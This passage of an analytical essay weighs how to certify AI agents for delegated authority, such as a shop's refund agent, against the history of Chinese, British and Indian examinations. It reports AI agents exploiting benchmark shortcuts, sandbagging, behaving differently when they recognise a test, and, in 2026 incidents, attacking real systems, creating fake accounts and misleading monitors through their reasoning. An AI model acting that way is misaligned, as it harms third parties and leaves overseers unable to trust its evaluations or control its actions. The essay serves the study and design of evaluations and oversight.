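The case for separate permissions is stronger for agents. Their skills are less reliably correlated than people's, and the confidence ratings described earlier suggest that they may not recognise the cases they are likely to get wrong. In the airline customer-service tasks in Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between agents' results on one task and on another was only 0.08. Luck partly explains the low correlation, because most tasks had a single trial, but there is still little support here for judging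 an agent on one task by its success on another.

Separate permissions need more testing because each exam is another chance for the agent to pass by luck. If a shop tests 20 permissions with 95% confidence and the agent falls just short of the standard on all of them, it will still pass about one. Each permission also needs a boundary that the harness can check, such as "refunds up to $50". A permission for "simple refunds" would leave the agent to decide whether it applies.

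Some tasks don't justify a detailed examination. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent with a general safety certificate could get standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they want permissions that adapt to the risk. The shop could reasonably let any certified agent look up a delivery date and reserve its own tests for actions that move money.

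### The refund agent's permissions

The shop can now set its agent's permissions. It tests the agent on new requests drawn at random within each category and calculates the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The results here are invented. The acceptable failure rates are based on the $1.50 cost of a check and the largest refund in each band, and assume that a wrong refusal costs $75 in lost business.

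| Action | Wrong decisions in test | Highest likely rate | Affordable rate | Permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay up to $50 | 6 of 600 | 2.0% | 3% | No approval needed |
| Pay $50 to $100 | 3 of 600 | 1.3% | 1.5% | No approval needed |
| Pay $100 to $200 | 4 of 600 | 1.5% | 0.75% | Employee approves |
| Pay up to $100 on an account with three recent refunds | 18 of 300 | 8.8% | 1.5% | Employee approves |
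| Refuse a refund | 20 of 600 | 4.8% | 2% | Employee approves |

The agent was wrong on 0.67% of refunds between $100 and $200, which is below the highest error rate the shop can afford. But 600 trials are too few to rule out a true rate twice that limit. At the same observed rate, the shop would need more than 25,000 trials to be confident that the true rate is below the limit, so it would do better to improve the agent or keep the approval step.

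Some actions need approval regardless of the agent's score. These include refunds above $200, second refunds on the same order, and refunds to a card other than the one used for payment. The shop also forbids the agent from changing the refund policy. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that the harness first check whether an action is forbidden, then whether it can be allowed automatically, and send everything else to a person.

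*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that relying on test scores, which an attacker might manipulate, is acceptable beneath a fixed ceiling like the one in Shajari's scheme. For refunds, the ceiling has to limit the total as well as each payment, since a thousand wrong refunds of $50 cost $50,000. The shop therefore limits refunds to $2,000 a day across all copies of the agent. If a fraudster finds a way to trick the agent on Friday evening, the shop can lose at most $6,000 by the end of Sunday.

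## Coaching, cheating and inflated scores

The supplier of the refund agent loses a sale if the agent fails, so it has a strong reason to raise the score. It could improve the agent's decisions, for example by training it on a wide range of disputes. It could teach the agent the format of the examination, such as the length and layout of answers that score well. It could obtain the questions and answers in advance. Or it could corrupt the marking, by bribing the employee who marks the test or by building an agent whose answers fool an automatic marker.

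Learning the subject is the only method of preparation that reliably improves an agent's performance on the job. Learning the format helps a little at first, because an agent that knows the refund policy shouldn't fail for writing its decision in the wrong box. After that, it raises the score without improving the agent's decisions. An agent with stolen answers or a corrupt marker can pass without any ability. These methods overlap in practice. Someone who memorises a good model answer learns some of the subject, a lot about the format, and possibly the exact answer to next year's question.

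### The eight-legged essay

Chinese examiners had to mark a great many scripts. Elman (2014) estimates in *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* that by 1500 about 1.5 million men sat the local examinations, 75,000 went on to the provincial ones and 6,000 reached the capital. By 1850 the number sitting the local examinations had tripled.

From the 1480s, candidates had to write eight-legged essays, which made marking easier. The candidate introduced the topic in two sentences, elaborated on it in a few more, then argued the point through paired, parallel passages in a set order, and concluded. An examiner who knew the form could read quickly, compare essays and defend the mark.

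The same regularity made coaching profitable. Commercial printers began selling successful essays in the sixteenth century, at first in pirated editions, and in 1587 the government suggested reprinting the best ones as examples. Facts and Details' *Exams in 19th Century China* quotes a nineteenth-century account of village high schools, which describes pupils memorising model essays "by the score and even by the hundred". Teaching suffered too. Elman describes how the state's county schools became little more than testing centres, and compares this to an America where students could enter medical school by passing a test, without going to college first.

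The form allowed good argument. *Classical Reasoning in Late Imperial Chinese Civil Examination Essays* (2022) discusses an essay by Wang Ao, a fifteenth-century master of the form, on whether a ruler can be poor when the people are rich. Wang used the required sections to argue against raising taxes, the kind of advice a good official was supposed to give an emperor. But candidates who had memorised Wang's essay could reproduce his argument without being able to construct one of their own. Questions on practical matters didn't always help, because candidates could answer one on flood prevention with quotations from the classics and the remark that a harmonious society would have no floods.

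Examiners also began to run out of new topics. They took many from the Four Books, which are short, so over the centuries publishers could print an essay on almost every likely passage. Some examiners responded by joining phrases from unrelated passages to make a topic that nobody had prepared. This stopped candidates from relying on memorised essays, but it tested their ingenuity on meaningless topics, which had even less to do with a magistrate's duties than the original passages did.

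The results still had some value despite coaching on this scale, since the examination graduates in Liu and Zhang's study did somewhat better in office than the other magistrates. Memorising hundreds of essays and using them well takes ability and persistence, which are also useful in a county office.

### Sealed names and punished examiners

The Chinese state put as much effort into stopping fraud as into setting questions. From the late tenth century, officials covered candidates' names before marking. In the early eleventh century, they began having clerks copy the scripts so that examiners couldn't recognise a friend's handwriting. Under the Ming and Qing, guards searched candidates for hidden notes and shut them in separate cells to write.

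Candidates who had bribed an examiner got round the sealed names and the copying by agreeing in advance to put certain words at certain places in the essay, which the clerk then copied. Suen and Yu (2006) argue in *Chronic consequences of high-stakes testing?* that memorised essays, a focus on test-taking skills and cheating persisted throughout the history of the imperial examinations and took new forms whenever the state acted against them. They expect the same of any high-stakes examination. One country's record can't establish that, but this one covers some 1,300 years, and the cheating persisted even though governments were willing to execute people to stop it.

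Rumours of corruption followed the 1657 provincial examination in Jiangnan. According to Academia Sinica's *Administrative Punishments for the Case of Malpractice in the Jiangnan Provincial Examination*, the Shunzhi Emperor made all 112 successful candidates sit the examination again in his presence. Fourteen failed and lost their degrees, and eight more failed another test the following year. The emperor had the chief examiner, his deputy and seventeen assistants executed.

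The retests measured whether the graduates were good enough, not whether they had bribed an examiner. About 80% passed both times, and some of them may have paid a bribe when they could have passed without it. Some of those who failed may have been honest men who wrote badly with the emperor watching. A fresh examination is therefore more useful than a list of bribes to a principal who wants to know how many false passes a scandal has produced.

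Executions did not end the cheating. Gabbiani (2016), in *Corruption and its Enemies*, recounts how Bojun, the president of the Board of Revenue, was put to death in March 1859 after a scandal in the examination for the capital region. A Victorian magazine article, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, describes what was probably the same case, in which someone had secretly passed the head examiner an essay that the candidate had not written.

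Severe punishment also hurts examiners who may have done nothing wrong. In 1397 the first Ming emperor received a list of successful candidates who all came from the south, and northern candidates protested. An investigation supported the examiners, but the emperor exiled the chief examiner, executed a leading investigator and issued a new list of 61 names, all from the north. The World of Chinese's *Three Famous Chinese Imperial Examination Cheats* concludes that the truth is still unclear. A lopsided list can result from fraud or from better schools in one region, and the emperor had no record of the marking that could show which was the cause.

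### Crammers, coaching courses and Vyapam

Macaulay's committee expected candidates for the Indian Civil Service to cram, and wanted to give no credit for a subject that a candidate knew only slightly, so the Civil Service Commissioners deducted marks for shallow knowledge. Private tutors in London, known as crammers, adapted, and by the 1870s they had prepared a large share of the successful candidates. Dislike of the crammers was one reason the government lowered the age limits later that decade, hoping to recruit boys straight from school, but the crammers then taught younger boys.

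Nobody measured how much the crammers added to a candidate's marks, but researchers have tried to measure the effect of coaching on modern admission tests. In a 2009 review for the National Association for College Admission Counseling, Derek Briggs found that coaching raised scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, by about 30 points on a 1,600-point scale. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where scores rose by 10 to 20 points, or between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. A gain of a fifth of a standard deviation moves an average candidate from the 50th percentile to the 58th, far less than coaching companies have often advertised.

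Advertised gains are larger partly because they are the difference between a student's scores before and after the course, and students usually do better when they simply retake a test. A 2007 meta-analysis by John Hausknecht and colleagues found that people who retook an ability test gained about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. The gain was larger when people were coached between attempts, and when the second test had the same questions.

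Fraud can produce much bigger gains. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, a board known as Vyapam ran the entrance test for medical colleges and recruitment tests for many government jobs. After arrests in 2013, investigators uncovered a business in which paid experts took the exam for candidates or sat close enough for clients to copy. Other candidates left their answer sheets blank for officials to fill in later. Police arrested more than 2,000 people, and in 2017 India's Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of 634 medical admissions.

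Guards at the door and coded scripts do little to prevent this kind of fraud, because the officials who assigned the seats and stored the answer sheets took part in it. The equivalent for the shop would be an employee who can edit the agent's results before the owner sees them.

### Brazil raises the stakes

If people prepare harder when more depends on a test, their scores might become less informative. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) checked this in *Stakes and Signals*, using a Brazilian examination that mattered much more to some students than to others.

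Brazil introduced the ENEM in 1998 to publish information about how well high schools were doing. Federal universities, which charge no tuition and are highly selective, began in 2009 to admit students on their ENEM scores instead of setting their own tests. Some switched at once and others took five years or more. Most Brazilians attend university in their home state, so the stakes for similar students depended on where they lived and when they finished school. The study compares changes in states whose universities had switched with changes in states where they had not. It covers final-year students at schools where many sat the ENEM anyway, which keeps the mix of candidates roughly constant.

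Higher stakes favoured richer students. A complete switch to the ENEM widened the score gap between private and public school students by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 10%. Private school students' scores rose, while public school students' scores barely changed. The gap between public schools and private schools with a test-focused curriculum widened more, by 0.18 standard deviations.

Yet the scores also became better at predicting who would succeed at university. Their correlation with completing a degree rose by 0.033, and with enrolling in college by 0.036. Reyes and colleagues put the increase at roughly 10% to 30% across the measures of staying in college and graduating. The increase also appeared among students on the same course at the same university, so it wasn't only because higher scores got people into better universities. The results for earnings are inconclusive because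 many of the students had only just started work.

An earlier version of the study examined what the private school students had learned. Reyes and colleagues found that the gap in correct answers widened in all seven areas of mathematics, and by at least 0.8 percentage points in 29 of the 30 skills on the test. If the students had just practised a few tricks, their gains should have been limited to a few kinds of question. The gap was also no more likely to widen on topics in one coaching company's study guide than on other topics. The skills that improved most tended to be those that best predicted later success.

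The improvement in prediction is small in absolute terms, and it doesn't show that all the extra preparation was useful. Family money helps students both to prepare for an examination and to stay at university, so scores that reflect it more strongly could predict graduation better without measuring ability any better. Many students in the low-stakes group were also preparing for the universities' own tests, so part of the change was a shift in what students studied. The ENEM also follows the school curriculum closely, so it is hard to prepare for without learning something that universities want.

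Still, the study is good evidence that preparation doesn't always spoil a test. It also suggests why AI agents may be different. A student who gets through a year of practice papers shows persistence and takes it to university. When a supplier prepares an agent, the persistence belongs to the supplier's engineers, and the shop gets only what the training changed in the agent. The agent may understand refunds better, or it may only score higher on the test.

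### Contamination and tuning

Contamination, the AI counterpart of a stolen exam paper, occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train models on large amounts of web text, and people publish benchmarks and discuss the answers online.

One way to measure the effect of contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. They may have seen the old questions too, but they had also learned the arithmetic. Contamination is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong. The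 models in the study are long out of date, but the method still works.

The shop's old refund requests are safer than a public benchmark because they have never been on the web. But if the shop has given the supplier those same requests to train the agent, the agent has already been trained on the examination questions. The shop should set the examination requests aside before it gives the supplier any records.

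Suppliers can also tune an agent to an examination by training it on practice questions of the same kind, sometimes millions of them. This may teach the job very well if the practice questions are as varied as the work. The shop can check by comparing the agent's gains on practice questions with its gains on new requests. If training raises the score from 80% to 95% on the practice questions and from 80% to 88% on new requests, eight points of the gain carried over to new work and the other seven came from learning the practice set. Suppliers can inflate a score further, without any training, by testing several versions of the agent and submitting the one that scored highest by luck.

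### What agents can find during the test

A human candidate in a locked cell has a brush, paper and perhaps a hidden note. An AI agent may have a search engine, a file system and the ability to run programs because its work requires them, and some of these tools may lead it to the answer.

Suppose the shop tests its agent on refund requests it has already settled and gives the agent access to the order database. The agent looks up each order, as it should, and the database shows whether the shop eventually paid the refund. The agent can get full marks by repeating that decision, which won't be available for new requests.

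Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, offer a method for detecting such cases. An auditor has to establish three links:

- exposure: the test made an unintended shortcut available
- use: the agent relied on it
- credit: the marker awarded points for the result

If the refund agent saw the past decision but worked out its own answer from the complaint, it was exposed to the decision but didn't use it. If it copied the decision and the marker rejected the answer, the score is not inflated. The auditors don't need to decide whether the agent broke a rule, since looking up an order is part of its job. Sometimes the agent does nothing to exploit the fault, as when a broken marking program gives points to an invalid answer.

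Where a fair comparison exists, the inflation is the difference between two scores on the same task:

*G* = *S*(with the shortcut) − *S*(as intended)

One way to get the second score is to remove the shortcut and run the task again. If the refund agent scores 0.95 with the past decisions visible and 0.80 with them hidden, *G* is 0.15.

The audit covered 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 produced most of the runs, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each record contained all the evidence for an inflated score.

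| Benchmark | Runs audited | Affected | Share | Chosen because they looked suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 | 67.0% | No |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 | 66.7% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 | 21.7% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 | 10.8% | Yes |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 4 | 9.5% | No |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 8 | 9.4% | Yes |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 9 | 8.7% | No |
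| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 | 7.7% | Yes |
| WildClawBench | 105 | 6 | 5.7% | Yes |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 | 4.5% | No |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | No |
| MLS-Bench Lite and four internal test sets | 820 | 0 | 0% | No |

The two highest rates are not typical. Excluding those two benchmarks and the runs the auditors had picked out as suspicious, 21 of 1,377 runs (1.5%) were affected. This figure should be treated with some caution, because 981 of those runs came from internal test sets, and several of the auditors work for Tencent's Hunyuan team, which develops AI models. The rate on the four remaining public benchmarks was 4.5%.

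The audit of Frontier Science covered only the 494 of 960 attempts that passed. About two thirds of those passes were affected, or about a third of all attempts. The benchmark's questions come from published research, and in most of the affected runs the agent found the paper and copied its solution. Some of those agents might have solved the problem anyway, and finding the right paper may be most of what a firm wants from a research assistant. The score is misleading only as a measure of independent reasoning, which the benchmark was meant to test.

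The judge made mistakes too. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, 29 of the 31 runs it flagged were copied from a source, a precision of 0.94. But it caught only 29 of the 38 copied runs, a recall of 0.76. If those runs are typical, the true share of affected passes is nearer 80% than 67%. The judge also wrongly flagged two of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer itself, which would be worrying if a certifier used its verdicts to disqualify agents. It seems to make this error less often elsewhere, since it matched all 21 human labels on another benchmark and flagged none of the 820 runs in the table's last row.

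GPT-5.5 judged the Frontier Science runs of two models, itself and Kimi K2.6. It found inflated scores in 65.0% of its own passes and 69.7% of Kimi K2.6's. That difference could be due to chance, so it is no clear sign that GPT-5.5 favoured itself.

In the five cases with a fair comparison, *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, a faulty marking program gave full credit to an empty submission. In another, the order of the test data revealed part of the solution, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. These cases show how large the inflation can be when a shortcut works, but they are too few and too carefully chosen to give an average.

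### Defences and how they fail

Hidden questions stop working once someone has seen them. In 2009, the first year in which Brazilian universities used the ENEM for admission, thieves took test booklets from a printing company and the government had to postpone the examination. *Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that 37.7% of the 4.1 million registered candidates then missed the first day. Questions for AI agents can leak without a theft. If the agent's model runs on the supplier's computers, every question passes through them during the test, and the supplier may keep a copy. The shop should treat a question as public after one use unless the supplier has agreed not to store it.

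Repeated attempts can also reveal hidden answers. Suppose an examination has 100 yes-or-no questions and the supplier learns the exact score after each attempt. The supplier can recover all 100 answers in about 100 further attempts by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rises or falls. An examiner can prevent this by limiting attempts and reporting only whether the agent passed, although honest suppliers then learn less about what to fix.

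Fresh questions solve both problems, but they cost money and may be harder or easier than the old ones. The examiner can check for this by mixing in some unused questions of known difficulty. Refreshing is cheaper if the aim is only to rank agents. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the rankings. A shop certifying an agent can't do this, because it needs the error rate on ordinary requests. Good agents get most of those right, so this selection would remove most of them.

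Replacing the questions may also leave an old shortcut in place. If the shop replaces all its refund requests but leaves the past decisions in the database, the agent can copy the answers to the new requests as easily as the old ones.

Isolating the agent from the answers removes the shortcut. Shao and colleagues recommend storing answers and marking programs where the agent can't reach them, varying any pattern that would give away the answer, and resetting the test environment between runs. For each request, the shop could restore a copy of its database as it stood on the day the request arrived, which would remove the past decision but keep everything the employee could see at the time.

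Isolating an agent too much during the examination changes the job being tested. If the agent can look up a parcel with the carrier at work, it should be able to do so in the examination, but by then the carrier's website shows where the parcel ended up. If the shop blocks the website, it no longer tests whether the agent checks deliveries. The shop could build a copy of the site with the old information, but this takes effort and the copy may contain mistakes.

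Work samples reduce the harm from coaching, because practising for them is much the same as practising the job. But they don't prevent cheating, and realistic tests often contain more shortcuts than artificial ones. In a simulated office, an agent can look for the answer in old emails, shared folders and notes from the last person who handled the case, while a multiple-choice paper offers few places to look.

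Audits of the agent's records can catch shortcuts that the examiner didn't foresee. But they can't detect an answer that the agent memorised in training, since recalling it may leave nothing unusual in the record. The agent used memorised answers in three of the 53 labelled Frontier Science runs, and the judge flagged none of them. Shao and colleagues treated these runs as outside the audit's scope. To guard against memorised answers, the shop needs to test the agent on requests that arrived after the model's training ended, or get evidence from the supplier about what the training data contained.

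### A record of how the agent worked

Human examiners see little more than a candidate's finished answers. The Shunzhi Emperor could order a retest, but he couldn't find out how any of the 112 candidates had produced his original essay, or make them forget any questions they had bought.

An examiner can record every search, file, tool call and draft an AI agent makes or uses. If the record shows that the agent found a past decision, the examiner can remove that decision and run the same agent on the same request again, without any memory of the earlier attempt. This isolates the effect of the shortcut far better than retesting a person, who will remember the first paper and may have studied since. The method assumes that the agent's behaviour in an examination is representative of its behaviour at work.

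The shop can have an employee check a random sample of 60 of the agent's correct answers instead of reading every record. If the employee finds no shortcuts, the shop can be 95% confident that shortcuts produced fewer than 5% of the correct answers. This assumes that the employee spots every shortcut in the sample. If the employee does only as well as the audit's AI judge, which missed about a quarter of the copied solutions, the limit rises to about 6.5%.

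## Behaviour under examination and behaviour in post

An agent that takes no shortcuts in its examination may behave differently at work, as people do. A clerk who is patient and careful while an examiner watches may be impatient and careless by the second week on the job.

### Maximum and typical performance

In his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* (1949), the psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished maximum performance, the best a person can do, from typical performance, what the person usually does. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied the distinction to jobs in 1988. They argued that people show their maximum performance when they know someone is assessing them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to sustain the effort only briefly. Most examinations meet all three conditions.

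Researchers timed supermarket cashiers on standard trolleys of groceries and compared the results with till records from their ordinary shifts. The two speeds correlated at only about 0.15 among new cashiers and between 0.3 and 0.4 among experienced ones. A 2012 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and Daniel Whitman put the average correlation between best and day-to-day performance at about 0.42 across many kinds of work. At that correlation, if both follow bell curves, about 64% of people who are above average at their best are also above average from day to day.

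An official with delegated authority can do more harm than a slow cashier, who wastes a little of the shop's time. Ability may even make the harm worse, since someone who understands a tax register well is also better able to falsify it. Authority therefore requires good conduct as well as ability, and conduct is a matter of typical performance.

AI agents don't get bored with a job, but they can perform worse at work than in the examination if the shop gives them less time or money for each task. The shop can remove this mismatch by testing the agent under the limits it will have at work. Differences in conduct between the examination and the job are harder to find.

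### Character in the examination states

Han officials recommended some men for office as "filial and incorrupt", so the stated ground of selection was conduct. The later examinations relied on the belief that years of studying the Confucian classics formed a person's character. A good essay on honesty shows that the candidate knows what honesty requires.

The Qing court also barred magistrates from serving in their home provinces and graded them every three years, partly on integrity. From the 1720s it paid them "silver to nourish honesty", which was usually at least ten times a county magistrate's nominal salary of 45 taels a year. Spending this much suggests that the court did not trust the examination to select honest men.

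British reformers made a more modest claim. When critics said that marks could not show integrity or judgment, Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, replied in 1853 that competition had at least as good a chance as patronage of finding these qualities. In principle, patronage had an advantage, because a director might have known a nominee since childhood. In practice, according to accounts Robertson cites, some nominees were "too idle or too stupid" for the work, and one director found places for nearly all of his nineteen children.

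Northcote and Trevelyan wanted a separate inquiry into each candidate's moral fitness. Officers in India signed a covenant that restricted private trade and gifts. They earned high salaries and could expect a large pension if they avoided dismissal. Patronage appointees had much the same terms, so these incentives probably don't explain the differences Robertson found between the two groups. But commendations, tax receipts and famines are poor measures of honesty, and Wood's claim about integrity remains largely untested.

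### Integrity tests

Modern employers sometimes use integrity tests to assess applicants' honesty. Some of these tests include questions about whether applicants have ever stolen from work and what they think of people who do. Others use personality questions to infer honesty. In the revised estimates of hiring methods described earlier, integrity tests and general ability tests each had a correlation of 0.31 with job performance.

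Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found weaker correlations in 2012, when they pooled 104 studies of integrity tests. The correlation was 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with misconduct such as theft and unexplained absence. Studies by companies that publish the tests found a correlation with performance of 0.27, against 0.12 in other studies. The correlation with misconduct was 0.42 when employees reported their own and 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. People who admit to bad attitudes on one form may simply be more willing to admit to bad behaviour on another, which would inflate the 0.42 figure. But employers never discover most theft, so their records probably make the tests look less predictive than they are.

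Even a useful test will reject many honest people, because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants would steal, and that a test flags 60% of them and 20% of the others. It would flag 30 thieves and 190 honest applicants. Thieves would make up 2.6% of the 780 who pass, compared with 5% of all applicants.

Applicants can also guess which answers the employer wants. This is a bigger problem with AI agents, which have usually been trained on a lot of writing about how to behave well. An examiner learns more by giving the agent an opportunity to misbehave and recording what it does than by asking it what it would do.

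### Whether agents notice the test

That method works only if the agent would behave the same way outside the test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator Apollo Research have shown that leading models can very reliably distinguish tests from real use.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), gives figures from Anthropic's automated audits, which put a model in invented situations and look for misconduct. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three slightly older models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus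 5.

As cheema points out, Anthropic published little about how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction. Noticing a test does no harm if the agent then behaves as usual. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, which say the model may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real.

Earlier experiments suggest that models often behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misconduct rose somewhat. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and further experiments indicated that this accounted for part of the improvement. Developers have since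 replaced both models.

An agent that recognises when it is being tested could make a certificate much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a refund agent handles 300 test requests without misconduct, but recognises the test in 43% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 171 requests are evidence of how it will behave at work. At 95% confidence, the highest misconduct rate compatible with the result is then roughly 1.8% (3 ÷ 171), instead of the 1% it would be if all 300 requests counted. If the agent recognised the test 95% of the time, only 15 requests would count, and the limit would be about 18%. These figures assume that the agent recognises ordinary and tempting requests as tests equally often. Temptations can look staged, so the real limits may be higher.

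Realistic tests reduce the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a test of whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish the test runs from records of real use. They found no confirmed sabotage by four models, although two often refused to take part in some of the research. This is better evidence than a clean result on a test that the models recognised as a test, but it covers only one kind of job. The shop's old refund requests have a similar advantage, because real customers wrote them.

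### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have little reason to do this in an examination that grants permissions for high scores, so sandbagging matters more in safety tests where a high score leads to restrictions.

In December 2025, AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance by AI models. One team prepared five models, training some to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training with a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of the other models too, so a sudden improvement doesn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. The trial could not show how often models deliberately underperform without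 being trained to.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists several limitations of its assessment, including the possibility that hidden capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

### Tests that reached real systems

The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. In 2026, several Claude models caused or risked serious harm while treating real systems as part of an exercise.

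Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July, and a fuller assessment in September added a fourth. In each case, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a fault in an outside partner's test environment left the model connected. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is normal in such tests.

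Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that check new packages. One machine leaked login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end it, but the command didn't work, and the model then entered a third party's machine.

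Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had shown each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, on its own, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised only about 1% of it as real during the incident.

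The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes. Adding signs that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that they might be real, but hardly affected what it did. Telling it plainly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Reminding it to stay within the limits of the task stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

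Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It said the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut how often the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%. The shop's test should therefore check separately whether the refund agent knows a payment is real and whether it knows it is allowed to make that payment.

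AISI had a similar incident in July, though in that case the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of those 10 runs, and it had 43 runs in total. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

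In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran the model in simulated copies of the test. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. An integrity questionnaire would have missed this, since the model gave the right answer and acted against it. Its answers also depended on who it expected to read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, compared with 13% otherwise.

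An agent's belief that it is in a test can therefore hide faults that appear at work, or produce recklessness that the agent wouldn't show if it knew the consequences were real. The second problem affects Anthropic's attempt to reproduce the incidents in a simulation with 150 runs. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, correctly this time. The automated auditor was also trying to provoke misconduct, so the figures are not estimates of how often the models would do this at work.

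The drop in misconduct between Mythos 5 and its successors is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right for delegated authority, because an agent that excuses harm whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will sometimes mistake a real situation for one.

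Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. They had also failed to distinguish between two candidate versions of Mythos 5, one trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and one trained without them. The version trained without them did slightly worse on the conduct tests, but within the range of normal variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

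### Why METR judged the risk low

In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misconduct by its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training for good conduct, and thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misconduct.

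The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review's reasoning is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to grant more authority to more capable agents. An untrustworthy agent can be safe to use while it is unable to do harm, but its users have to reconsider once it gains that ability.

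### Incentives and records

An official who behaves well in the examination but badly in office risks dismissal, disgrace and prison. Shajari counts such penalties among the restraints that agents lack. A firm can replace some controls on its staff with software, such as a required second approval for large payments, but it has no obvious software equivalent for the professional obligation that makes an accountant refuse an improper instruction.

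The main reply is that firms can record and replay an agent's conduct, as Anthropic did with the incidents. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases, a kind of search that nobody can run on a magistrate's career. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The reply depends on the quality of the records. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that current models still seem bad at hiding misconduct and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. It adds that logs are little use if an agent can tamper with them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning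 led it to conclude that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

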